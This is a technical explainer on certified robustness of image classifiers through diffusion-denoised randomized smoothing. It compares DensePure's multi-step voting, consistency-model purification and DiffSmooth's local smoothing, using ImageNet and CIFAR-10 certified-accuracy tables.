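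| N | K | p | Lower bound | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 400,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.899 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.964 | 0.90 |

Without a vote, drawing more outer samples can't raise this image's radius above 0.64, the value at p = 0.90 exactly. The inner vote helps only because most of the errors come from the denoiser's randomness. On the three copies where a wrong class leads, the vote removes even the occasional right answer, so it would lower p if such copies were common.

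If all 10,000 copies of an image receive the right label, an inner vote cannot improve the count. The certified radius is then 3.20σ, and only more outer samples or a higher σ can raise it.

### What the certificate does not promise

The 0.1% chance of error in each certificate matters little over a whole test set. With 500 images, the number that Xiao and colleagues and *DiffSmooth* use, Cohen and colleagues' correction for these errors subtracts about one point from the certified accuracy, at 99.9% confidence in the result. The correction doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which is larger, with a standard error of about two points for an accuracy near 70%.

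The certificate guarantees only that a label is stable, so a certified label can still be wrong. When Cohen and colleagues predicted ImageNet labels at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 noisy copies per image, the system abstained on 1% of images and returned a wrong label on 30%. Nearly all of those wrong labels were the smoothed classifier's true predictions, not sampling errors. If a denoiser reliably turns a rare dog breed into a common one, the wrong breed can be certified with a large radius. Certified accuracy does not count such images as correct, but a user who sees only a label and a radius cannot tell whether the label is wrong.

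The guarantee covers only perturbations that are small in ℓ2 distance. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values, so a radius of 1.0 covers a change of only about two thirds of a brightness level, out of 255, to every value. The maximum radius at σ = 1.0 with 10,000 copies is 3.2, which covers a change of about two levels. Brightening the whole image by ten levels is an ℓ2 change of about 15, which is far outside any radius in this field, although a person would barely notice it.

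A small certified radius does not mean that an attack exists, either. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that returns −1 on a central interval and +1 everywhere else. Its smoothed version returns +1 at every point, so no attack can succeed, yet the certified radius at the centre can be arbitrarily close to zero. A higher certified accuracy therefore means that more has been proved about a classifier, but one with a lower certified accuracy could be as hard to attack in practice.

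The certificate applies only to the complete randomized procedure that was certified. Changing K, the number of denoising steps b, the local noise σ′ or the number of local draws m creates a different base classifier with its own p. Xiao and colleagues certify most of their results with K = 40 and b = 10, which takes 400 diffusion calls per noisy copy, and also test K = 10 and b = 2, which takes 20. A company that certifies the 400-call version and deploys the 20-call version has no guarantee for the deployed system until it certifies that version separately.

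Using fewer outer copies in deployment leaves the smoothed classifier unchanged and only makes the estimate of its answer worse. Cohen and colleagues' prediction rule returns the top label only if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies and two competing classes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, using 1,000 copies instead of 100 cut the abstention rate from about 12% to 4%.

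An attacker can raise that share considerably without leaving the certified radius. The image with a lower bound of 0.97 at σ = 0.5 has a radius of 0.94, and at a distance of 0.81 the probability of its top label may be as low as 0.60. The smoothed classifier still returns the right label there, but a system that uses 100 copies would abstain about nine times in ten. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a chosen margin over the others. That smaller radius is the one that matters for a system that must give an answer.

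## Running several denoising steps and taking a vote

A randomly denoised image can show the wrong object even when the right class is the most likely one given the noisy copy. Denoising the same copy many times and taking the most common label should then recover the right class. Xiao and colleagues built DensePure on this idea, using the same pretrained diffusion models and classifiers as the one-step method without any further training.

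### The procedure

The base classifier in DensePure takes one noisy copy and does the following:

1. Find the matching timestep t* and rescale the noisy copy, exactly as in one-step denoising.
2. Choose b timesteps, spaced evenly from t* down to 1.
3. Run the reverse process through these timesteps only, adding fresh Gaussian noise between one step and the next.
4. Repeat step 3 K times from the same noisy copy, with a different random seed each time.
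5. Classify each of the K images and return the most frequent label.

The certification program runs all five steps on every outer sample and computes the binomial bound from the N resulting labels. At the usual settings of b = 10 and K = 40, an ImageNet certificate takes 4 million calls to the diffusion model, compared with 10,000 for the one-step method.

Skipping timesteps requires a rescaled noise schedule, because each step now has to remove as much noise as all the steps it replaces. To go from timestep t to the next chosen timestep t′, the denoiser computes

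β = 1 − ᾱ_t / ᾱ_t′

x_t′ = [x_t − (β / √(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε̂] / √(1 − β) + √v · z, with z ~ N(0, I)

where ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise. The variance v of the fresh noise lies between β and the slightly smaller value β(1 − ᾱ_t′)/(1 − ᾱ_t), and the network also predicts where in that range it should fall for each colour value.

At σ = 0.5, for example, t* is about 258 on the usual linear schedule with 1,000 timesteps. With b = 10, the chosen timesteps are about 26 apart, and β for the first jump is about 0.12, compared with only 0.005 in the original schedule. A program that skips timesteps but keeps the original β would leave most of the noise in the image. The certificate would still be valid, but the classifier would do badly and the radii would be small.

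### The effect of more steps and more votes

Let s(y) be the probability that denoising a noisy copy y once leads to the right label. Without a vote, the base classifier returns the right label with probability p, the average of s(y) over all noisy copies. With a vote, p is the average of V(s(y)), where V(s) is the probability that a class wins a vote of K draws if each draw gives that class with probability s.

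Voting has no effect when b = 1. The denoiser adds fresh noise only between steps, so with a single step all K runs return the same image and the same label. Taking forty votes instead of one would only multiply the compute by forty.

Without a vote, Xiao and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall as the number of denoising steps, b, grew, probably because of the randomness when b is above 1. When they took a vote, accuracy rose with b, which they attributed to the better images that more steps produce. They compared b = 2, 5 and 10 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, and found the same pattern at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 and on CIFAR-10.

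*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* makes a different criticism of multi-step denoising, that the network's errors accumulate over the steps until the result differs a good deal from the clean image. This probably happens to some extent, but it does not fit the ablation well. If these errors pushed every run in the same direction, voting would not remove them, and accuracy with a vote would fall as b grows. Instead it rises, so fresh randomness is the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy without a vote.

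The same pattern appears in a task unrelated to certification. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a diffusion model on 10,000 chess puzzles. The model solved 62.5% of them with one step, 56.0% with a single 20-step sample, and 63.8% with a vote over eight such samples, which took 160 network calls. The paper also reports that voting helps only to the extent that the samples differ, and that samples made with very few steps hardly differ.

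The number of votes matters too. At b = 10, Xiao and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose with K and levelled off near K = 40, which is why they chose that value. Simple arithmetic shows what a vote of this size can do. Suppose that only two classes ever appear and that ties are split at random:

| Class's share of single draws | Wins with K = 5 | Wins with K = 10 | Wins with K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
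| 40% | 32% | 27% | 10% |
| 55% | 59% | 62% | 74% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A vote over 40 draws picks the leading class for nearly every noisy copy where that class has a share of 70% or more. The winner is seriously uncertain only when the shares lie between about 40% and 60%, and these copies need many more votes. For example, a class with a 55% share needs about 270 votes to win 95% of the time. If few noisy copies are this evenly balanced, certified accuracy should level off at about the point where Xiao and colleagues saw it do so.

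Real code rarely breaks ties at random. The usual function for finding the largest count picks whichever tied class is listed first. With two classes and K = 40, a class that each draw picks with probability 40% therefore wins the vote 13% of the time if it is listed first and 7% if it is listed second. The certificate is valid under either tie-breaking rule, as long as certification and deployment use the same one.

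With more than two classes, a class can win with much less than half of the draws. If the right class has 40% and six others have 10% each, a vote over 40 draws picks the right class about 99% of the time. This matters on ImageNet, where the wrong answers may be scattered over many similar classes. Voting there can almost always classify a noisy copy correctly even when a single draw is usually wrong.

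Voting amplifies whichever class leads on a noisy copy, and it cannot recover information that the noise destroyed. If "fox" leads with 60% on a noisy copy of a cat photograph, a single draw still gives "cat" 40% of the time, but a vote of 40 draws gives "cat" only 10% of the time. Voting can even change the smoothed classifier's label. Suppose that 30% of a photograph's noisy copies always give "cat", while the other 70% give "cat" on 30% of draws and "fox" on the rest. Without a vote, "cat" gets 51% of the labels and the smoothed classifier correctly returns "cat". With a vote of 40, "cat" falls to about 30% and the smoothed classifier returns "fox".

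### Where the theory and the algorithm differ

The theorem about where DensePure keeps the right label assumes an idealised denoiser that always returns the most probable clean image. The algorithm instead samples 40 images and takes a vote on their labels. Xiao and colleagues present the vote as an approximation to the label of the highest-density region, but the two labels can differ.

A noisy copy might have come from a cat in any of eleven poses, with probability 5% each, or from a single fox image, with probability 45%. The fox is the most probable image, so the idealised denoiser in the theorem returns "fox" every time. The cats together have probability 55%, so a vote of 40 samples returns "cat" 74% of the time, and a very long vote would do so almost always. The voting algorithm does better here because only the label counts. With a perfect denoiser and classifier, a long vote chooses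 the most probable class, which is the best any method can do from the noisy copy.

The central theorem describes which inputs the idealised denoiser labels correctly. Take one image x₀ of the right class and one image x₁ of another class at distance d. The denoiser prefers x₀ for every input on x₀'s side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line between them. Rearranging the theorem's condition gives the distance from x₀ to that boundary:

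m = d/2 + (σ²/d) · log [p(x₀) / p(x₁)]

If the two images are equally common, the boundary lies halfway between them at any σ. If the wrong image is more common, the boundary moves towards x₀, and it moves further at higher noise. For the two dog breeds that differ in a small patch, with d = 1.73, m is 0.87 when both are equally common. When the wrong breed is ten times as common, m is 0.78 at σ = 0.25, 0.53 at σ = 0.5 and −0.46 at σ = 1.0. A negative m means the idealised denoiser gets even the unaltered image of the rare breed wrong.

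Each additional wrong image cuts the region along another flat boundary, leaving a convex set around x₀. Every other image of the right class has its own set, and the denoiser gives the right label anywhere in the union of these sets. Pushing a photograph of one cat towards another cat therefore does not help an attacker. Xiao and colleagues argue that the union may be much larger than the region around any single image, because neighbouring sets can join.

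The reported radii don't measure this union, because randomized smoothing uses only the share p of noisy copies that receive the right label. With two candidate images the two approaches agree, since p is Φ(m/σ) and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) therefore equals m, except where sampling limits it. With many candidates they give different results, because the certificate has to hold for the worst arrangement of the region consistent with p. The experiments therefore support the algorithm but do not test the claim that the union is large.

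The paper also shows that the learned denoiser approaches the exact one as the training loss falls. This result compares continuous-time processes, so it doesn't cover the extra error from taking only ten steps.

### What the vote recovered

Xiao and colleagues certified 500 images from each of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with N = 10,000 on ImageNet and N = 100,000 on CIFAR-10. They also reran the one-step method of Carlini and colleagues with the same models. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the one-step result first and the DensePure result second:

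| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.0 → 84.0 | 74.0 → 77.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 71.8 → 75.6 | 59.8 → 67.0 | 47.0 → 54.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 64.6 → 67.8 | 57.8 → 61.4 | 49.2 → 55.6 | 40.6 → 50.0 | 31.0 → 42.2 | 19.0 → 25.8 |

The gain is 2 to 3 points at radius zero and grows with the radius, reaching 7.6 points at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5 and 11.2 points at radius 2.0 with σ = 1.0. With the best σ at each of the five radii above zero, the gain averages 7.3 points, in line with the 7% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract.

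Voting should help less at radius zero than at radius 2.0. At radius zero, an image needs the right label on only a bare majority of its noisy copies, and a vote seldom changes which class has the majority. At radius 2.0 with σ = 1.0, it needs the right label on about 98% of its copies, and voting makes that label nearly certain on many copies where it was already likely. Among the images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly at σ = 1.0, 48% reached radius 2.0 with one step and 62% with DensePure. About a third of the images still fail at radius zero, and a larger K probably wouldn't correct many of them. The gain is smaller at radius 3.0, at 6.8 points, because certifying an image there with 10,000 copies requires the right label on almost all of them.

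The rerun of the one-step method is the right baseline for these gains. At radius 1.5 it gave 47.0%, whereas Carlini and colleagues had published 38.1% with the same diffusion model and classifier. Comparing DensePure's 54.6% with the published figure would raise its apparent gain from 7.6 to 16.5 points. The two experiments used different samples of images, but a gap of nearly 9 points is about three times what chance differences between samples would normally produce, so something else in the set-up probably differed too.

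On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, DensePure gained 2.8 points at radius 0.25, 8.4 at radius 0.5 and 8.8 at radius 0.75. At σ = 0.5, it gained 6.4 points at radius 1.0, going from 31.0% to 37.4%. At σ = 1.0, it gained between 5 and 7 points at every radius, including radius zero, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 55.0%. It lost accuracy only at radius zero with less noise, by 0.4 points at σ = 0.25 and 0.6 at σ = 0.5, or two and three images out of 500.

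### Convolutional classifiers

The main results use large transformer classifiers trained on extra data. Xiao and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, an older design, at σ = 0.25, each trained only on the dataset it was tested on. With a Wide-ResNet on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 73% to 81% at radius zero, from 67% to 72% at radius 0.25 and from 48% to 61% at radius 0.75. With a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, it rose by 4, 11 and 13 points at the same radii.

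The transformer on ImageNet gained less in this comparison, 3 points at radius zero and 2 at radius 0.25. This is probably because the convolutional networks handle blur worse, so they gain from the sharper multi-step images as well as from the vote. On CIFAR-10, DensePure with the convolutional network did better than the one-step method with the transformer at every radius above zero, which is useful for anyone without a very large classifier. On ImageNet, the convolutional network with DensePure was ahead at radius zero, by 81% to 77%, but behind at radius 0.25, by 72% to 76%.

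These figures are less precise than the main ones. They are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 images. The one-step transformer also scores 77% at radius zero here but 82% in the main ImageNet results at the same σ. At that sample size, a gain of 13 points is probably real, but a gain of 2 or 3 may not be.

In another ImageNet test, Xiao and colleagues used b = 2 and K = 10, which takes 20 diffusion calls per noisy copy instead of 400. With two convolutional networks, Wide-ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, DensePure still outperformed the one-step method at all three noise levels.

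### A second test with five votes

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, reran DensePure as a baseline for a method of their own. They used the same kind of diffusion model and the same classifier on 250 ImageNet images, with noise levels up to σ = 2.0 and either one vote or five. They report two measures. Certified accuracy at radius zero counts an image only if the procedure returns the right label without abstaining. Clean accuracy counts an image whenever the right label is the most frequent one, even if the lead is too small to certify. Each cell shows certified accuracy first and clean accuracy second, in per cent:

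| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 62.0 / 69.6 | 38.4 / 55.2 | 26.8 / 46.8 |
| DensePure, one vote | 57.6 / 68.4 | 40.0 / 58.0 | 25.6 / 46.4 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 / 68.4 | 45.6 / 55.2 | 31.2 / 45.2 |

At σ = 1.0, taking several random steps without a vote lowered certified accuracy by 4.4 points, and five votes recovered nearly all of the loss. At the two higher noise levels, five votes beat the one-step method by 7.2 and 4.4 points. So the vote helps in a separate implementation too. At σ = 1.0 and radius zero, it did not beat one-step denoising, whereas Xiao and colleagues found a gain of 3.2 points, but the standard error with 250 images is about 3 points, so the two results are compatible. Five votes are also much weaker than 40. If each draw picks a class with 70% probability, that class wins a vote of five 84% of the time, which still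 leaves many wrong labels among the outer samples.

Voting did not raise clean accuracy, which stayed the same at σ = 1.0 and fell by 2.8 points at σ = 1.5 and 1.2 points at σ = 2.0. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this to the vote amplifying the leading class. On easy images the vote strengthens the right label, and some images go from abstention to a certificate. On hard images with several strong candidates, it can strengthen the wrong one. They tracked the label counts of individual images in their own method, which also uses a vote, and found that the procedure abstained anyway on every image the vote made wrong, so certified accuracy did not fall. The drops in DensePure's clean accuracy amount to seven and three images, too few to prove much, but voting could slightly reduce the accuracy of a system that must always answer.

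### Sharp images from a single call

DensePure needs hundreds of diffusion calls per noisy copy, and several groups have looked for ways to get the same benefit with less computation. One approach removes the randomness from the reverse process, so that no vote is necessary. The reverse process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which turns a noisy image into a clean one without adding fresh noise. At every noise level it gives the same distribution of images as the random process. The deterministic sampler that Carlini and colleagues tried solves this equation step by step.

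*Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a consistency model to reach the end of the path in one call. A consistency model is a network that maps any point on such a path directly to its clean end. It normally learns this from an existing diffusion model, by training on pairs of neighbouring points on a path until it returns the same image for both. The network receives the noisy copy and the matching noise level, and its output goes to the classifier.

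Their illustration uses a dataset of two equally common numbers, 1 and −1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the noisy value is 1, one-step denoising returns the average of the two numbers weighted by how likely each is, which is 0.24 and never occurs in the data. The ODE returns 1, since it always ends at the data point on the same side of zero as the noisy value, which here is also the more likely one.

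The example favors the ODE because both values are equally common. Suppose instead that 1 makes up 90% of the data. To reproduce the overall distribution, the ODE sends the lowest tenth of noisy values, those below about −1.9, to −1. But 1 is the more likely origin of every noisy value above about −4.4. At this noise level, the ODE recovers the wrong value 13% of the time, compared with 16% for a single random draw and 10% for a vote over many draws. So even an exact solver gets only part of the benefit of a vote when some classes are rarer than others. Li and colleagues also note that the ODE guarantees a realistic image but not one with the original meaning.

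They fine-tune the consistency model on noisy training images to bring its output closer to the clean original. They measure closeness with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal features for the two images rather than their pixels. Fine-tuning with pixel distances did not help, and at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 it made the outputs less like real images. This is expected with squared error, which is smallest for a blurry average of the possible clean images.

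Li and colleagues tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images with N = 10,000 and reported the best result over σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 at each radius, in per cent. The first row uses the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues had used. The second and third use EDM, the newer diffusion model from which Li and colleagues' consistency model learned:

| Denoiser | Calls per copy | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
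|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, older model | 1 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| One step, EDM | 1 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| ODE in several steps, EDM | several | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Consistency model | 1 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 1 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

The paper claims an average gain of 5 points over the one-step method, which is correct for the first row. About 2 of those points come from the newer diffusion model, since one-step denoising with EDM already gains them. The consistency model adds about 1.6 points and the fine-tuning another 1.6. With 500 images, gains this small are uncertain at any one radius, though they are all positive at every radius above zero. At radius zero, the newer diffusion model and the fine-tuning each lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The consistency model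 does about as well as the multi-step ODE solver, so using a single call loses little or no accuracy.

Fine-tuning the denoiser also helped with two classifiers besides the transformer. Li and colleagues compared it with Diffusion Calibration, an earlier method that adjusts the diffusion model to suit one particular classifier, here a Wide-ResNet. With the much smaller ResNet-56, their version had a certified accuracy of 57.6% at radius 0.5, compared with 52.6% for Diffusion Calibration. With the Wide-ResNet, the two were nearly equal. Fine-tuning the transformer classifier instead of the denoiser gave 63.4% at radius 0.5, about the same as the last row of the table, and fine-tuning both gave 64.8%.

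Measurements by Li and colleagues complicate the account of realistic images. They compared the denoised images with clean ones as a collection, using the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better and good image generators for CIFAR-10 score below 10. The consistency model scored 60 at σ = 0.25, 155 at σ = 0.5 and 350 at σ = 1.0. Fine-tuning lowered the first score to 20.5 but the last only to 338. At high noise, the outputs are evidently still far from real photographs, regardless of what an exact solver would return.

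The method also lacks results on 256 × 256 ImageNet images, the size at which large-radius certification is hardest. No consistency model was publicly available for that size, and training one was too expensive for the group, so they tested 100 ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels, with σ no higher than 0.25. Accuracy at radius zero rose from 53% to 61% with the consistency model and to 69% after fine-tuning. At radius 0.25 it rose from 15% to 19% and then 21%, but these gains are within the sampling error for 100 images.

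### Leaving out the denoised image

A more radical way to save computation is to skip producing the clean image. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to predict the class directly from the noisy copy, using the idea of a diffusion path in training.

In the first stage, the network trains on pairs of noisy versions of the same photograph. Both versions contain the same noise pattern at neighbouring strengths, so they approximate adjacent points on one path. The network learns to give the two versions similar internal representations and different photographs different ones. Since the representations at each noise level must agree with those at the next lower level, heavily noisy images should end up with representations close to those of the clean images. A second loss compares cropped or otherwise altered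 versions of clean images, which keeps the network from settling on trivial representations. In the second stage, the network trains on noisy images with class labels.

Lei and colleagues report that this model's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 5.3 points higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' one-step method on average over all radii, and up to 11.6 points higher at the larger radii. They also report that it uses roughly one eighty-fifth of the computation.

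Lei and colleagues can no longer use off-the-shelf models. They have to train a large network on noisy images, which denoised smoothing was meant to avoid, and a user who already has a good classifier cannot plug it in. For someone with the resources for that training, though, the result casts doubt on the need for a denoised image. At large radii, a network that learns from noisy images can match or exceed the gains that DensePure gets from 400 diffusion calls per copy, although the two groups measured their gains in separate experiments.

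## Adding local smoothing after denoising

Lei and colleagues avoid the denoiser by training a network on noisy images. *DiffSmooth*, by Jiawei Zhang and colleagues, keeps the denoiser. It denoises each noisy copy with one call to the diffusion model, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and passes the result to a classifier trained on noise of about that strength. The second round of noise is called local smoothing, and σ′ denotes its standard deviation.

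### The procedure

For one noisy copy, the base classifier does the following:

1. Stretch the copy to the −1 to 1 scale, denoise it in one step at the timestep that matches 2σ, and convert the result back to the 0 to 1 scale.
2. Add m independent draws of Gaussian noise of size σ′ to this one denoised image.
3. Run the classifier on the m resulting images and record its confidence in every class.
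4. Average the confidences and return the class with the highest average.

The rest of the certification is standard. Each of the N outer samples contributes one label, whatever m is, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). The local noise σ′ can affect the radius only through p. With N = 10,000 and m = 21, as in the main ImageNet experiments, one certificate takes 10,000 diffusion calls and 210,000 classifier calls.

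Averaging confidences can give a different answer from a vote. Suppose three draws give "cat" confidences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, and "fox" the remainder. A vote over the labels returns "fox", but DiffSmooth returns "cat" because the average confidence in "cat" is 0.62.

More importantly, local smoothing starts all m draws from the same denoised image, whereas DensePure votes over 40 separate reconstructions. If the denoiser hallucinates a clear fox, all m noisy versions show that fox. Local smoothing can therefore help when the classifier is uncertain about a blurred image, but it cannot correct a hallucination.

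The paper's pseudocode draws new local noise for each noisy copy, while the conference slides describe a fixed set of m draws. Either version is valid if certification and deployment use the same one.

### Why it needs a noise-trained classifier

An off-the-shelf classifier would do badly here, because step 2 adds back the kind of noise that the denoiser removed. Zhang and colleagues therefore use classifiers trained on noisy images. Some are the Gaussian-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues, and others come from SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on noisy images that a simulated attacker has also altered. No such version of the large BEiT transformer existed, so they fine-tuned one on noisy ImageNet photographs for 30 epochs at each noise level. Anyone who has only an ordinary classifier also has to fine-tune it on noisy images.

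This training is still simpler than training on denoised images, because it only adds Gaussian noise to clean photographs and doesn't require running the diffusion model over the training set. One classifier can also serve several values of σ, since its training noise has to match σ′ and not σ. The example commands on the project's code page certify at σ = 0.5 with classifiers trained at 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the method needs both the denoiser and the local noise. In the first, they removed the denoiser and added local noise directly to the noisy copies, using σ = 0.5 and a classifier trained at the same noise level. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius zero fell from 56.8% without local noise to 32.0% with σ′ = 0.25 and 2.2% with σ′ = 0.5.

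They explain that the noisy copy is already much further from the original than a denoised image would be, so more noise only corrupts it further. More specifically, independent noises with standard deviations 0.5 and 0.25 add up to √(0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.56, which is 12% more than the classifier was trained on, and two noises of 0.5 add up to 0.71. Even the smaller mismatch was evidently too much for the ImageNet classifier. On CIFAR-10, σ′ = 0.25 made almost no difference (64.2% against 65.0%), though σ′ = 0.5 cut accuracy to 44.8%. The experiment shows that averaging over extra noise does not help a classifier whose input already has the amount of noise it was trained on, though how much it hurts depends on the network.

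The second ablation kept the denoiser and removed the local noise. ResNet-50s trained on noisy images, using either Cohen and colleagues' method or SmoothAdv, then had a certified accuracy of at most 29.6% on ImageNet at radius 1.0, compared with 48.2% with local smoothing. An ordinary ResNet-50, trained without noise, reached 33.0%. The gap was much wider at radius zero, where the ordinary network reached 67.4% and the noise-trained ones 48.0%.

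The cause is again a mismatch, but in the opposite direction. One-step denoising produces a smooth, slightly blurred image, which a network trained only on heavy noise classifies badly. Adding noise of size σ′ returns the image to the kind of input the network trained on. A single draw is enough for that, so part of the 18.6-point gain comes from undoing the mismatch and the rest from averaging. Certified accuracy rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues increased m from 1 to 21, which shows that averaging also helps.

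### Choosing σ′ and m

Averaging over local noise steadies the label because it limits how much the average confidence can change when the denoised image x̂ moves. Let F̂(x̂) be the classifier's average confidence in a class over all possible draws of local noise around x̂. Because confidences lie between 0 and 1, the result on smoothed functions that Cohen and colleagues cite applies here too, so Φ⁻¹(F̂) changes by at most d/σ′ when x̂ moves by a distance d.

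If two noisy copies of a photograph have denoised images 0.5 apart, and the classifier's average confidence in "cat" is 0.90 on the first, then with σ′ = 0.5 its average confidence on the second is at least 0.61, so both get the same label. With σ′ = 0.25, the confidence on the second could be as low as 0.24, so the labels could differ. Real denoised images are often further apart than this, so the bound guarantees little in practice, but it shows the trade-off. More local noise makes the labels of different copies agree more often, but it also hides more of the image.

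The table shows this pattern in certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 with m = 21. Each row uses a classifier trained at that row's σ′, so differences between rows reflect both the local noise and the training.

| Training | σ′ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 51.0 | 36.2 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 54.0 | 39.6 | 26.6 | 17.4 | 9.6 |
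| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 53.0 | 40.2 | 29.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.0 | 47.8 | 39.6 | 31.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.12 | 52.0 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 34.4 | 26.8 | 19.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.0 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 33.8 | 28.0 | 22.0 |

With SmoothAdv, raising σ′ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers certified accuracy by 8 points at radius zero and raises it by 10 at radius 2.0. Among images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, the share still certified at radius 2.0 rises from 23% to 50%. Even at radius zero, σ′ = 0.12 did worse than 0.25 for both kinds of training, perhaps because a classifier trained on so little noise can't handle the denoiser's errors at σ = 1.0.

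Zhang and colleagues recommend a small σ′ for small radii. For large radii, they recommend a σ′ close to σ for classifiers trained on plain Gaussian noise and about σ/2 for classifiers trained with SmoothAdv, which are already more stable. One check on the second rule is the average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images with misclassified images counted as zero. It was highest at σ′ = σ for the Gaussian-trained ResNets at every σ on both datasets, although on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 it was only slightly higher than at σ/2. With SmoothAdv, σ/2 was best wherever they could test it, except on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. They could not test it on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 because no SmoothAdv classifier trained at 0.12 was available. BEiT was also trained with Gaussian noise, but its average radius was highest at σ/2. The rules are still a reasonable starting point for a search.

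Zhang and colleagues conclude that m = 5 draws are enough in practice, and the example commands on their code page use this setting. Averaging five independent draws reduces the standard deviation of the confidences to 45% of that for a single draw, and averaging 21 reduces it to 22%. Running the commands unchanged will probably give slightly lower figures than the published ones.

The classifier was trained on sharp photographs with added noise, but it now receives blurred ones with added noise. Zhang and colleagues found that making the local noise slightly stronger than the training noise offsets some of this difference. They add 0.03 to σ′ on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet they add 0.01 when σ = 0.25 and 0.02 at higher σ. They do not explain why this works. A plausible reason is that blurring removes fine variation, leaving less of it than in the training images, and the extra noise makes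 up for the loss.

They repeated the ResNet-50 experiments on ImageNet without the correction. The correction raised the average certified radius in nine of twelve settings, lowered it in two and left one unchanged. The largest improvement was from 0.938 to 1.000, with SmoothAdv at σ = 1.0 and σ′ = 0.25. So the correction helps a little in most cases, and a method probably won't fail without it. Anyone reproducing the results will need to set the increase by hand, because the example commands use 0.01 at σ = 0.5 for both datasets, which is less than the paper specifies for either.

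### Certified accuracy compared with direct training

Because DiffSmooth needs a noise-trained classifier, the natural comparison is with the same classifier under ordinary randomized smoothing, without a diffusion model. These are the ImageNet results for ResNet-50, on 500 test images with N = 10,000. Every row takes the best setting at each radius:

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
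|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training alone | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Gaussian training, DiffSmooth | 66.2 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| SmoothAdv alone | 66.6 | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| SmoothAdv, DiffSmooth | 66.2 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| Boosting | 68.0 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary classifier, one-step denoising | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |

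The denoiser and local noise together raise the Gaussian-trained network's certified accuracy by 7 to 11 points at radius 0.5 and beyond, and the SmoothAdv network's by 4 to 7 points. They don't improve it at radius zero. The Gaussian-trained network gains more because it was less stable on its own.

Boosting combines several noise-trained networks into an ensemble to make the predictions less variable. It is 1 to 4 points below the best DiffSmooth result at every radius above zero, and the standard error with 500 images is about 2 points. At radius zero, Boosting is ahead, which contradicts the paper's statement that DiffSmooth beats every baseline at every radius. For a ResNet-50, DiffSmooth is about as good as a strong ensemble without a diffusion model, and perhaps slightly better.

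On CIFAR-10, the classifier is a ResNet-110 and N is 100,000:

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training alone | 75.0 | 60.0 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Gaussian training, DiffSmooth | 78.2 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| SmoothAdv alone | 73.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
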